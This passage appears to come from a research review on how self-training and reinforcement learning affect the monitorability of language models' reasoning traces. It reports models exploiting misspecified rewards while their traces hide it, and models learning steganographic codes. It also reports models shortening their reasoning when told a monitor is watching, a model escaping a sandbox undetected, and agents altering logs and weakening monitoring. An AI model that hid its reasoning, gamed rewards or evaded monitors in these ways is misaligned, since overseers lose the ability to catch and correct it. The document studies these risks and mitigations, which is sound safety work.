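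Redwood Research suspects that this matters more than the accidents. It currently guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's models don't clearly separate thinking from output and sometimes think in the output. Training that makes outputs look good would then shape the thinking as well. This is an informed guess that no experiment has tested yet.

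### When the check rewards the wrong thing

Traces can become uninformative without any pressure to hide something. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026), Yan and Hewitt trained three models on rewards that favoured something other than what the task asked for, and scored only the outputs. The last column below gives the range across the three models.

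| Task | What the task called for | What the reward favoured | Outputs that did this after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Fair scores for two answers that people liked equally | A higher score for the answer by a Gemini model | 93–100% |
| Coding | A correct program | A program that passes some tests but not all | 59–67% |

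Control models trained on the intended reward did these things in 11% to 15% of coding cases and never on the other tasks.

A monitor read each task and trace and judged whether the model was pursuing a different goal. On average, it flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward. On the length task, traces mainly discussed how to stay within the limit, while the answers could be three times too long. On coding, the traces in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only when the trace contained useful evidence, such as a draft of the program, and made no difference on the judging task.

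Yan and Hewitt argue that models mostly reason about what the prompt contains, while the reward can change what they do without a corresponding change in the trace. Monitorability can fall even when the prompt doesn't openly contradict the reward. When they removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability fell further for two of the three models and improved for the third, whose traces listed many topics to cover.

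These traces omitted the goal but still affected the output. When Yan and Hewitt gave traces from the length task to an untrained copy of the model, its answers exceeded the limit about as often as they did after traces that openly stated the goal. A long list of topics leads to a long answer, but a reader could understand the list, which is in plain English, without recognizing its purpose.

In a further experiment, another model compared outputs that had earned different rewards and wrote a description of what the reward favoured. Yan and Hewitt added this description to the prompt for half the samples in a new training run, and trained the model to write the resulting traces without the description in its prompt. The monitor then caught 85% of the exploiting outputs on average, but it also raised more false alarms about properly trained models, mostly on the judging task. The models still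 exploited the reward 79% of the time, so the method mostly left the behaviour in place.

### Hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text

None of these experiments produced reasoning that was both hidden and innocent-looking. But reinforcement learning against monitors has produced two related skills: writing in odd-looking codes and hiding messages (Mathew and colleagues, 2024). In September 2026, Schulz and colleagues tested whether a model that learns those skills is close to steganographic reasoning.

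In their tests, a model had to track something that changes step by step, such as a running total or which of five cups hides a ball. For the odd-looking code, it wrote each value in an unreadable form, with no other task. For a hidden message, the prompt supplied all the values, and the model only had to conceal them in an ordinary answer to another question. For steganographic reasoning, it had to calculate the values itself while writing such an answer. A monitor scored how suspicious the answers looked. The researchers switched off the trace and used the final output instead, because models have limited control over their traces, which could have masked the ability being measured.

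| How the model learned | Odd-looking code | Hidden message | Steganographic reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and examples in the prompt (eight models) | Improved the answers of one model, GPT-5.5 | Several models accurate and inconspicuous | Improved no model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning (a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model) | Almost immediately | About 100 steps | 69% of values correct after 760 steps, with 50% expected by chance |
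| Supervised fine-tuning (six models) | Within 200 steps | 300 to 2,100 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps in 6 of 11 tests, not learned in the other 5 |

When fine-tuning did teach steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as teaching the model to hide messages. Letting the model design its own method didn't help under reinforcement learning. The monitor's penalty for suspicious answers can't explain the failure, because the same penalty applied to hidden messages.

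In the failed runs, the first few values were right and the rest were guesses. Schulz and colleagues think the model worked out those few internally and then concealed them, which amounts only to sending a hidden message. To calculate the later values, it would have had to read the ones it had concealed and work from them. The successful models apparently did so. When the researchers corrupted one value after the first three or four, most of these models carried the error forward and none recovered the true sequence.

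They suggest the difficulty arises because the model must do too much at once: read the last hidden value, update it, conceal the result and continue a sensible answer about something else. They didn't design the experiments to test this explanation.

The one important exception was a visible task of trying out various ways to pack a bag, where all three methods produced steganographic reasoning. Many choices in such an answer are arbitrary, so they can carry information without interfering with the task. With only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 tracked a value through 24 steps and got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models tested this way failed. Under reinforcement learning, the Qwen model went from guessing to perfect accuracy in about 20 training steps.

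A larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, learned the same thing when its prompt described how to conceal the values and the reward covered only the final result. The smaller model stayed at chance in this version of the experiment.

*NEST* (2026) supports the main result with a broader test of prompting alone. It tested 34 models and found that the current leading ones could not sustain their reasoning while concealing it, and that they did better with meaningless filler text in every comparison.

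Schulz and colleagues regard their findings as reassuring, and the findings are good evidence that Skaf's substitutions don't lead easily to steganographic reasoning. They are less reassuring about future models. In each setting where only some models succeeded on the packing task, the more capable one did, and the researchers lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on frontier models. Arbitrary choices are also common in real work, such as an agent's choice of variable names when it writes a program.

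### What an answer filter alone would encourage

None of these experiments used repeated rounds of self-training with only an answer filter, so any conclusion about that case is an inference, mostly from reinforcement learning. Steganographic reasoning looks like the least likely outcome, because the filter doesn't favor traces that look innocent and concealment seems to make the task harder. If concealed traces led to the right answer 80% of the time and plain ones 90%, the ratio of concealed to plain traces would shrink by a ninth each round. A 1% share would fall to about 0.1% after twenty rounds. The larger Qwen model did learn concealment from an outcome reward, but it had instructions and no space for plain reasoning, whereas a model in ordinary self-training can write the steps down.

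Odd-looking codes are much easier to learn, but training gave Skaf's model an incentive to use them by penalizing plain words. There is little evidence so far that a working code emerges without such a penalty.

Omission needs much less, because a trace that leaves out what influenced the answer passes the filter as easily as one that includes it. STaR's third step even trains on such traces, because it leaves the hint out of the training data. If the answer check has a flaw, self-training will also favour outputs that exploit it, and Yan and Hewitt's results suggest that the traces may not reveal the exploit even when nobody has penalised the traces.

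Most models that people now use for self-training have already been through some of the pressures described above. Redwood Research warns that models trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its unmonitorable traces. In self-training this can happen in every round, so models can keep omitting things from their traces long after the original pressure has gone, as long as their answers remain correct.

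## What developers have measured across model generations

According to Xiong and colleagues, developers commonly fine-tune a base model on long chains of thought before applying RLVR. An earlier model often wrote those chains of thought. Text from earlier models can also reach later ones indirectly, because developers use models to rewrite training data and people post model outputs online that end up in pretraining sets.

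A habit of reasoning can outlast the training run that produced it if the next model is trained on the old model's traces. This is a slower version of the self-training loop, in which each round is a whole model generation. Suppose a faulty reward leads a model to omit the real reason for its answer in 20% of its traces, and the developer then repairs the reward. If the next model is first fine-tuned only on the old model's traces and copies them exactly, it starts at 20% too. If half the traces come from a clean source instead, it starts at 10%, and its successor, trained with the same mix, starts at 5%. Filtering traces for correct answers changes these figures only if traces with the habit reach correct answers more or less often than the others.

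### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing every trace that shows the habit may not stop this. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where such filtering failed. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

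Another of their experiments is closer to self-training. They made a teacher model misaligned, had it write reasoning traces for GSM8K, and kept only the traces with correct answers in which a judge model found nothing wrong. The student trained on these traces still picked up some of the misalignment, so a trait can pass through both an answer filter and a check of the text.

The effect largely depends on teacher and student sharing a starting model. A simplified version of the paper's proof shows why. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + d, where d is a small change. For any prompt, let J describe how the outputs change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

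Δ = η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · Δ = η · ‖J·d‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about. Training the student to imitate the teacher on lists of numbers therefore moves it partly in the direction that made the teacher favor owls, unless the change in the teacher doesn't affect those outputs. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, so the two factors no longer match and the overlap can have either sign.

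STaR meets this condition because every round trains the same base model on text from one of its own descendants. Resetting the weights may therefore protect less against inherited habits than it seems to. A new model generation with its own pretraining usually does not meet the condition, so habits can pass to it only through features of the text that any student could learn. Cloud and colleagues measured preferences and misaligned answers, not their students' reasoning quality, so applying the result to reasoning drift is an inference.

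### Two stand-ins for monitorability

OpenAI has published the most direct work on what changes a model's traces from one generation to the next. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

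CoT controllability is how often a model can change its trace as instructed while still doing the task. For the pencil problem, the instruction might be to reason without writing the number 58. No-CoT capability is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning, as when it answers "40" immediately.

To keep something out of its reasoning trace, a model would need to be able to either do the thinking internally or control the wording of the trace. Both abilities therefore matter for monitoring, but monitorability also depends on what a model tends to do.

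OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which announced a test of controllability in March 2026, warns that low controllability doesn't guarantee high monitorability. A model whose traces have drifted into gibberish would score badly on following instructions about them, but a monitor would still learn nothing from reading them.

Evidence is mixed on how closely controllability and monitorability move together. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading a monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls the relationship an open question. It also describes a finding that controllability predicts which models will obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring, but only for some instructions. The ability to start sentences in a prescribed way predicted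 this, but the ability to change letter case did not. An average controllability score over many instructions can therefore rise for reasons that have little to do with hiding reasoning.

In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) tested the link by deliberately raising controllability. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite the traces from 15,000 mathematics problems that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had solved correctly, each in the voice of a different character, such as "a deadpan rail scheduler who likes hamburgers". They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten traces with the original answers. Nothing in the data concerned monitors or hiding, but the model also became better at following quite different instructions about its trace, such as avoiding certain words.

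They then gave the model a main task together with a side task that a monitor was trying to detect. In one case, the main task was to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the side task was to copy a secret phrase into a file. The original model's trace mentioned both tasks. The retrained model still copied the phrase, but its trace mentioned only the sum.

Monitorability fell from 0.94 to 0.68, and to 0.22 when the model was told to hide the side task. The score, calculated as in the study by Xiong and colleagues, is the share of side tasks the monitor caught multiplied by the share of innocent traces it correctly cleared. The monitor was set to raise false alarms on about 5% of innocent traces. If the rate was exactly 5%, the scores would mean that it caught about 99%, 72% and 23% of the side tasks.

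This is good evidence that training on restyled traces can reduce what they reveal. It is less clear that controllability is the reason, because each training trace discusses one problem, and that alone might teach a model to leave a second task unmentioned. The model's final answers also became less accurate. With the first version of the recipe, it got 1.3% of problems right on AIME 2025, the next year's edition of the mathematics competition. A search over as many as 500 training configurations raised this to 43.3%, recovering only part of the lost accuracy.

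Side tasks were harder to hide when the model had to reason in writing to do them. On physics questions that required written reasoning, the retrained model scored 0.07 below the original, compared with 0.16 below on questions it could answer directly.

### The rise in controllability

In March 2026, models' limited control over their reasoning traces looked like a reason for optimism. The CoT-Control test pairs existing benchmark questions with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to each sentence. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reported scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher score, 36.1%, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models scored far higher, from 37.8% to 69.3%, when the instruction applied to their final output.

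The failures didn't come from misreading the instruction. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, wrote in its trace that it had done so, and then used it four more times.

Scores rose quickly over the following months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, all for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

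| Model | Traces altered as instructed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The fixed length matters because models have less control over their reasoning as they write more. The Decoder reports 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but at 10,000 characters (around 2,500 tokens of English), so those scores aren't directly comparable with the three in the table.

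Even at a fixed length, the table compares released products that differ in pretraining, architecture, data and reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which differences account for the large change between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Why reinforcement learning seems to push both ways

Wang and colleagues try to separate the causes, and their results for reinforcement learning appear to contradict the March study. In that study, OpenAI tracked an open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and found that its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. According to Yong and colleagues' summary of the November result, controllability rose during the reinforcement learning of Astra-class models.

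Trace length could explain part of the conflict. RLVR on mathematics tends to make traces longer, and an instruction that applies to every sentence is harder to follow throughout a longer trace. A model that breaks the instruction in 1% of sentences would complete a 20-sentence trace without a violation 82% of the time, but a 250-sentence trace only 8% of the time, even though its control over each sentence is the same. Comparing traces of equal length would show how much of OLMo's decline remains.

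The content of the training probably matters more. As its name suggests, the OLMo model was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting directly from a base model. Its reward depended on the final answer and not on following instructions about style, so that ability could decay, as can any property the reward doesn't check. Frontier models are trained with reinforcement learning on many kinds of work, much of which rewards them for following detailed instructions in their output. That skill could carry over to the trace through parametric spillover.

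Small experiments offer some support for this. Yong and colleagues compare their models with earlier ones that METR researchers had fine-tuned on 968 examples of following instructions about the trace. Fine-tuning on so few examples raised controllability modestly, so a large and varied training run could easily affect it without anybody intending it.

The models also differ in size and prior training. In the March study, larger open models were somewhat more controllable, although the effect tapered off. An Astra-class model may also have learned from the traces of a predecessor that already had some control, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. The OLMo run started with little such control.

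The two results are therefore compatible if "reinforcement learning" covers training runs with opposite effects on this skill. A direct test would train some copies of one model on mathematics alone and others on a mixture that includes instruction-following, then compare their traces at equal length. The OLMo run is the closer match to self-training that filters only on answers. It suggests that such training would make deliberate control of the trace less likely, but it does not rule out any other kind of drift.

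### Separating the data from everything else

Student models fine-tuned on traces from a more controllable teacher became more controllable themselves. Wang and colleagues conclude that model-generated data can raise controllability, as reinforcement learning can.

Unlike a comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a comparison between students of different teachers can isolate the effect of the traces if the students start from the same model and the two sets of traces are similar in length and difficulty. Otherwise, a student might score higher only because it learned to write less.

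It isn't clear how the student acquires the skill. If the teacher's traces follow instructions, the student sees examples of what to do. If they don't, the teacher may still write in a way that makes a trace easier to steer, such as planning a sentence before committing to it. Subliminal learning could also contribute where teacher and student share a starting model. The persona experiment shows that students can learn control from traces in one kind of style and apply it to instructions they never saw in training. A different model had rewritten those traces, which suggests that the students learned from features of the text itself.

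A single step from teacher to student also can't show whether the effect fades, holds or builds up over generations. To find out, a developer would have to train each student on data written by the previous one, with no other training in between. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that each student copies its teacher exactly, in which case a habit only persists. If each student showed the habit more strongly than its teacher, the habit would grow even without a reward for it.

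### Solving more without writing

No-CoT capability has grown over the same period, but self-training is probably not the main cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvements to pretraining and to some changes in architecture. They measure pretraining by perplexity, which is low when a base model predicts the next token of ordinary text well. Models built from base models with lower perplexity could solve more problems without a reasoning trace.

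draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same pattern and calls on all leading developers to publish the two figures together. The post also mentions a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, meaning that it passes text through the same layers several times. Looping would raise the limit on unwritten reasoning itself, which self-training leaves unchanged.

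*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on tasks they had to complete without a chain of thought. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks the model gets right half the time. This horizon doubled about every 373 days and had reached just over 3 minutes for frontier models. The median projection passed 25 minutes by the end of the decade.

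In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger jump in tests for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. None of the models the institute had tested earlier could solve problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes. These figures come from a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

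Going from 6 to 40 minutes is about 2.7 doublings, which would have taken nearly three years at the pace Gould and colleagues measured. The two scales use different tasks and different people for comparison, so 40 minutes on one doesn't mean the projection for the other has come true early. The institute's own before-and-after comparison doesn't have that problem, and gradual improvement alone can't easily explain its result. A change of architecture could, but comparing finished models can't establish it.

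This growth matters for reasoning drift mainly because it weakens the protection that hard tasks give. Once a model can do a step internally, filtering on correct answers no longer selects for traces that contain that step. In the experiments where small models learned to drop their steps, they needed deliberate training to do the steps internally. A better base model may already be able to do so when self-training begins.

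### Tests of monitorability itself

Some studies test monitoring directly by counting what a monitor catches when it reads the traces. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's main set of such tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They found that reading traces worked better than reading only a model's actions, that longer traces were typically easier to monitor, and that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce monitorability.

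That last finding dates from December 2025, before both the sharp rise in controllability and the models in question. It also measures something other than controllability, since a model can gain the ability to edit its trace without using it. Later comparisons are less reassuring. The GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models on OpenAI's standard tests. Astra's traces contain less incriminating evidence when the model misbehaves.

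Financial Express, citing the card, reports that Astra sometimes wrote a much shorter chain of thought when testers told it that a monitor was reading it. It also reports that at the highest reasoning settings, some successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls, with no chain of thought. In these cases there is no reasoning to read, however legible or faithful the model's traces usually are.

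Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor of its reasoning in some tests, but that the two performed similarly on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi takes this as a sign that such monitoring has little future where it matters most. OpenAI's card supports a narrower conclusion, since it compares only two models and the difference appeared in only some tests.

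The institute in London tests models from several developers before release. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had trouble doing so over traces of tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without an instruction.

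A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its episodes. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about its reasoning traces.

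All of these measurements are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. In one set of tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If models write differently when they expect a reader, a decline between two generations could partly reflect the newer model's better guesses about who is reading. OpenAI has seen agents cut their written reasoning sharply once they learn that a monitor is present.

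OpenAI's agents also tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with the record of their reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

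Google DeepMind has likewise acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. Since other developers have reported the same decline, a fault in one company's tests is unlikely to explain it. But the reports don't establish a shared cause, because all of these companies have been making their models more capable, changing their training and reusing model-written text at the same time. The models' answers were also improving, so even a clear fall in monitorability between releases is not reasoning drift in the strict sense, which requires answers to stay stable.

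## Ways to hold the reasoning in place

Filtering by final answer doesn't constrain the reasoning trace, so a developer who wants readable, honest reasoning has to constrain it another way. The simplest methods keep the model close to something that hasn't drifted, such as an earlier copy of itself or human writing. Others check or reward the trace directly.

### Anchors to an earlier state

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on distance from a reference model, usually the model that training started from:

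objective = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average runs over what the model in training writes, so the penalty falls on text that the reference would rarely produce. (Sullivan and Koller's drift measure runs the other way.) Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, estimate the KL term from each sampled output o as

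π_ref(o)/π(o) − ln( π_ref(o)/π(o) ) − 1

This is zero when both models are equally likely to write o, and about 1.4 when the model in training is ten times as likely as the other model to write it.

Suppose again that 1% of traces are in a shorthand that succeeds 95% of the time, and the rest are readable and succeed 90% of the time. If the step from trace to answer stays fixed, the penalised objective is highest when

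share of trace z ∝ (its share in the reference) · exp( s(z)/β )

where s(z) is the trace's success rate. If the two styles succeeded equally often, the exponential factors would cancel and the shorthand would return to 1%. Even a weak penalty therefore counteracts random drift, which an answer filter can't do. But the shorthand's five-point advantage multiplies its ratio to readable traces by exp(0.05/β). With β = 0.02, that factor is about 12 and the shorthand settles at 11%. With β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, the factor is e⁵⁰ and the penalty is no obstacle at all. DeepSeek's algorithm also rescales rewards, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

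DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the 10,400-step run that produced R1-Zero used 26 references. The supplement to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. In the example with β = 0.02, if training settled fully before each replacement, the shorthand would go from 11% to 60% to 95% under three successive references. A moving reference can slow drift but doesn't limit the total. A fixed reference with a large β would limit it, but would also reduce the reward, as Sullivan and Koller's third theorem describes.

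The equivalent way to limit drift in self-training is to restart from the base model each round, though habits can still survive in the training text. Koh and colleagues found that continuing from the previous model instead used less compute and raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% in one version of STaR and from 67.8% to 78.8% in another.

The average losses from restarting are larger than the loss on a typical test. In the main experiments with the first version, restarting lowered the score by 41 points on a test of causal reasoning but by an average of only 1.9 points on the other five tests. A developer could probably accept a loss that small on many tasks, but would have to check each one.

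Mixing human-written traces into every round works differently, because it adds readable text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote last. Suppose a share h of each training set is human-written and contains no shorthand. While the shorthand is rare, its share changes each round by a factor of

(1 − h) · 0.95/0.90

It therefore shrinks once h exceeds 5.3%. If the developer also applies the earlier length limit, which discards half of the model's readable traces, h must exceed 53%. A small amount of human data can keep a style from spreading if its advantage is small, but not if a second filter strongly favours it.

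Human-written solutions are expensive, and Guo and colleagues argue that they can also limit a model's performance. People often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from writing down. That was one reason for training R1-Zero without worked solutions.

Lu and colleagues (2020) proposed another kind of anchor in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. They copied a pretrained "student" model to make a "teacher" and trained the teacher on a task. The student then learned from text the teacher had produced, and they copied the improved student to make the next teacher. The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. The method reduced drift and improved task performance in a toy communication game and in the same kind of French–English–German game that Lee, Cho and Kiela had used.

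The loop closely resembles self-training, and its success suggests that learning from samples can remove some of the oddities that direct optimisation produces. But the networks were small and the messages short. Subliminal learning is another reason for caution, because the student and teacher share a starting model.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a real example of a developer retraining a model on filtered traces from its own line of models. DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between markers. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek thinks the mixing may have occurred because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

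DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages.

1. It sampled traces from R1-Zero on thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a language model used these as examples for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results. Where a trace mixed languages, the model had to translate it into the language of the question. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these traces.
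2. It trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning and added a reward for language consistency.
3. It sampled new traces from that model and kept only those with correct answers. It also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned the base model again from scratch.
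4. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness.

The pipeline therefore has two rounds of a method close to STaR, each restarting from the base model, with reinforcement learning in between. The table shows accuracy after each stage on AIME 2024, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and IF-Eval, which tests instruction following.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
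| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

Training on the readable starting data lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Later training recovered all of that loss, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% compared with 88.1%). The training stages differ in much more than readability, so these gaps don't cleanly measure its effect on scores.

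The language-consistency reward is simple:

reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency to the reward for the answer and tested its effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same starting data. Language consistency got steadily worse during reinforcement learning without the added reward, but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the consistency reward.

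In this small experiment, starting with readable data did not keep the traces in one language once training scored only the answers. Mixing languages also brought no clear benefit on mathematics, so the model could have kept writing in one language without doing worse there.

However, the reward measures only the proportion of words that are English, so "Eighteen walk vanish 40" gets a perfect score. A model could also raise its score by diluting foreign words instead of removing them. Ten Chinese words in a 100-word trace give a score of 0.90, and padding the trace to 200 words with English filler raises that to 0.95. DeepSeek still found the output after stage 2 "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so it added the filters in stage 3. In the last stage, traces still often mixed languages, particularly when the training questions came in several languages. DeepSeek also lowered the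 sampling temperature to 0.7 in that stage because higher values produced incoherent text.

### Checking the steps

A readable trace can still be wrong, so a stricter filter also checks the steps. Zhang ran five rounds of self-training with a filter that kept a trace only if it reached the correct answer and passed the automatic checker described earlier. This filter kept 52% of first-round traces, while the answer-only filter, run alongside it, kept 78%.

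| Filter | GSM8K after five rounds | MATH-500 after five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Most common answer among eight samples | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Correct answer | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Correct answer and sound steps | 91.0% | 51.2% |

The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems it never trained on. With the step check, accuracy and the share of correct-answer traces that passed the check were both still rising in the fifth round. Because the same checker filtered the data and measured the result, the rise in passing traces could partly reflect the model learning to satisfy the checker. The gains on MATH-500 are better evidence that the reasoning improved.

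The checker can let flawed traces through. A trace passes the arithmetic check if at least 80% of its equations are correct. It also passes if the program can't read any equations in it, so many rounds of filtering could favour vague traces.

The choice of questions also affects how much bad reasoning reaches the filter. Koh and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning behind correct answers on four datasets. When the loop favoured harder and less practised questions, flawed traces became 9% more common on average. A loop that moves on to harder material therefore needs a better check on the steps, but those steps are also harder to check automatically.

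Loss masking addresses a cruder failure, where reasoning traces disappear because the training data contain none. Developers can exclude parts of an example from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the model isn't taught to reproduce them. Twist and colleagues put an empty pair of reasoning markers in each example and tried two masks. One excluded only the empty section from the loss, and the other excluded everything except the final response. For comparison, they trained models on reasoning traces written by GPT-5-mini. The table gives the share of complete, non-empty traces after training for the two models where the results differed most.

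| Training data | Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No markers, no mask (default) | 0% | 45% |
| Empty markers, no mask | 71% | 80% |
| Empty markers, empty section masked | 62% | 69% |
| Empty markers, only the response trained | 54% | 53% |
| Traces from GPT-5-mini | nearly 100% | 22% |

Masking beat the default for both models, but leaving the empty markers in the data did better still. Masking was more useful for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, which otherwise lost all their well-formed chemistry traces. However, Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy peaked lower with masking (44% to 47%) than with GPT-5-mini's traces (55%). Nemotron-7B did better with masking, peaking at 51% and 56% with the two masks, compared with 49% with GPT-5-mini's traces.

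These experiments used outside data. In a self-training loop, where a filter can discard empty traces, masking could instead be used on good traces that contain a stretch of gibberish. A developer could keep such a trace but leave the gibberish out of the loss, so that a correct answer no longer reinforces it. This would target the harmless leftovers described earlier, but it requires a reliable way to find them.

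### Tying the trace to the answer

Correct, readable steps may still have little to do with the answer. Hase and Potts, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the simulator test in training, giving a trace a higher reward when it helps the simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question.

Suppose a model answers B because a professor in the prompt favours B, and would otherwise answer A. If its trace argues for B on the merits, the simulator wrongly predicts B for the version without the professor, and the model gets no reward. If the trace attributes the answer to the professor's influence, the simulator correctly predicts A. The reward therefore encourages the model to disclose an influence that a penalty on bad-looking reasoning would encourage it to leave out.

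The method covers only the kinds of change that the developer thinks to test. It also doesn't require the model to have used the text it writes. A model could add an accurate forecast of its own behaviour to a trace that doesn't affect its answer. This would help the simulator predict the model's behaviour and would help a monitor, but it would not make the steps influence the answer. The method also takes more compute. With eight traces per question and five changed versions, each question needs at least five more answers from the model and 40 predictions from the simulator.

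Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this kind of training as one case of a general objective that compares a model's responses to related inputs:

L(θ) + λ · E[ φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) ]

L is the ordinary training objective, x₁ and x₂ are related inputs, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's outputs. The function φ is 0 if the outputs are consistent with each other and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets how much weight φ gets. The formula has to keep the ordinary objective because a model that answers 40 to every question would be perfectly consistent but usually wrong.

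In a faithful trace, the model's description of its behaviour must match the behaviour. Suppose the pencil question includes the teacher's answer of 40, and the model gives the teacher's answer even when the prompt changes it to 38. The trace contains only arithmetic, so the description and behaviour conflict. Training can fix this by teaching the model either to mention the teacher in its trace or to do the sums. Pres and colleagues describe the first as aligning the description with the behaviour and the second as aligning the behaviour with the description.

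A consistency score alone doesn't determine which one happens, because a model that always copies the teacher and always says so would also score perfectly. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

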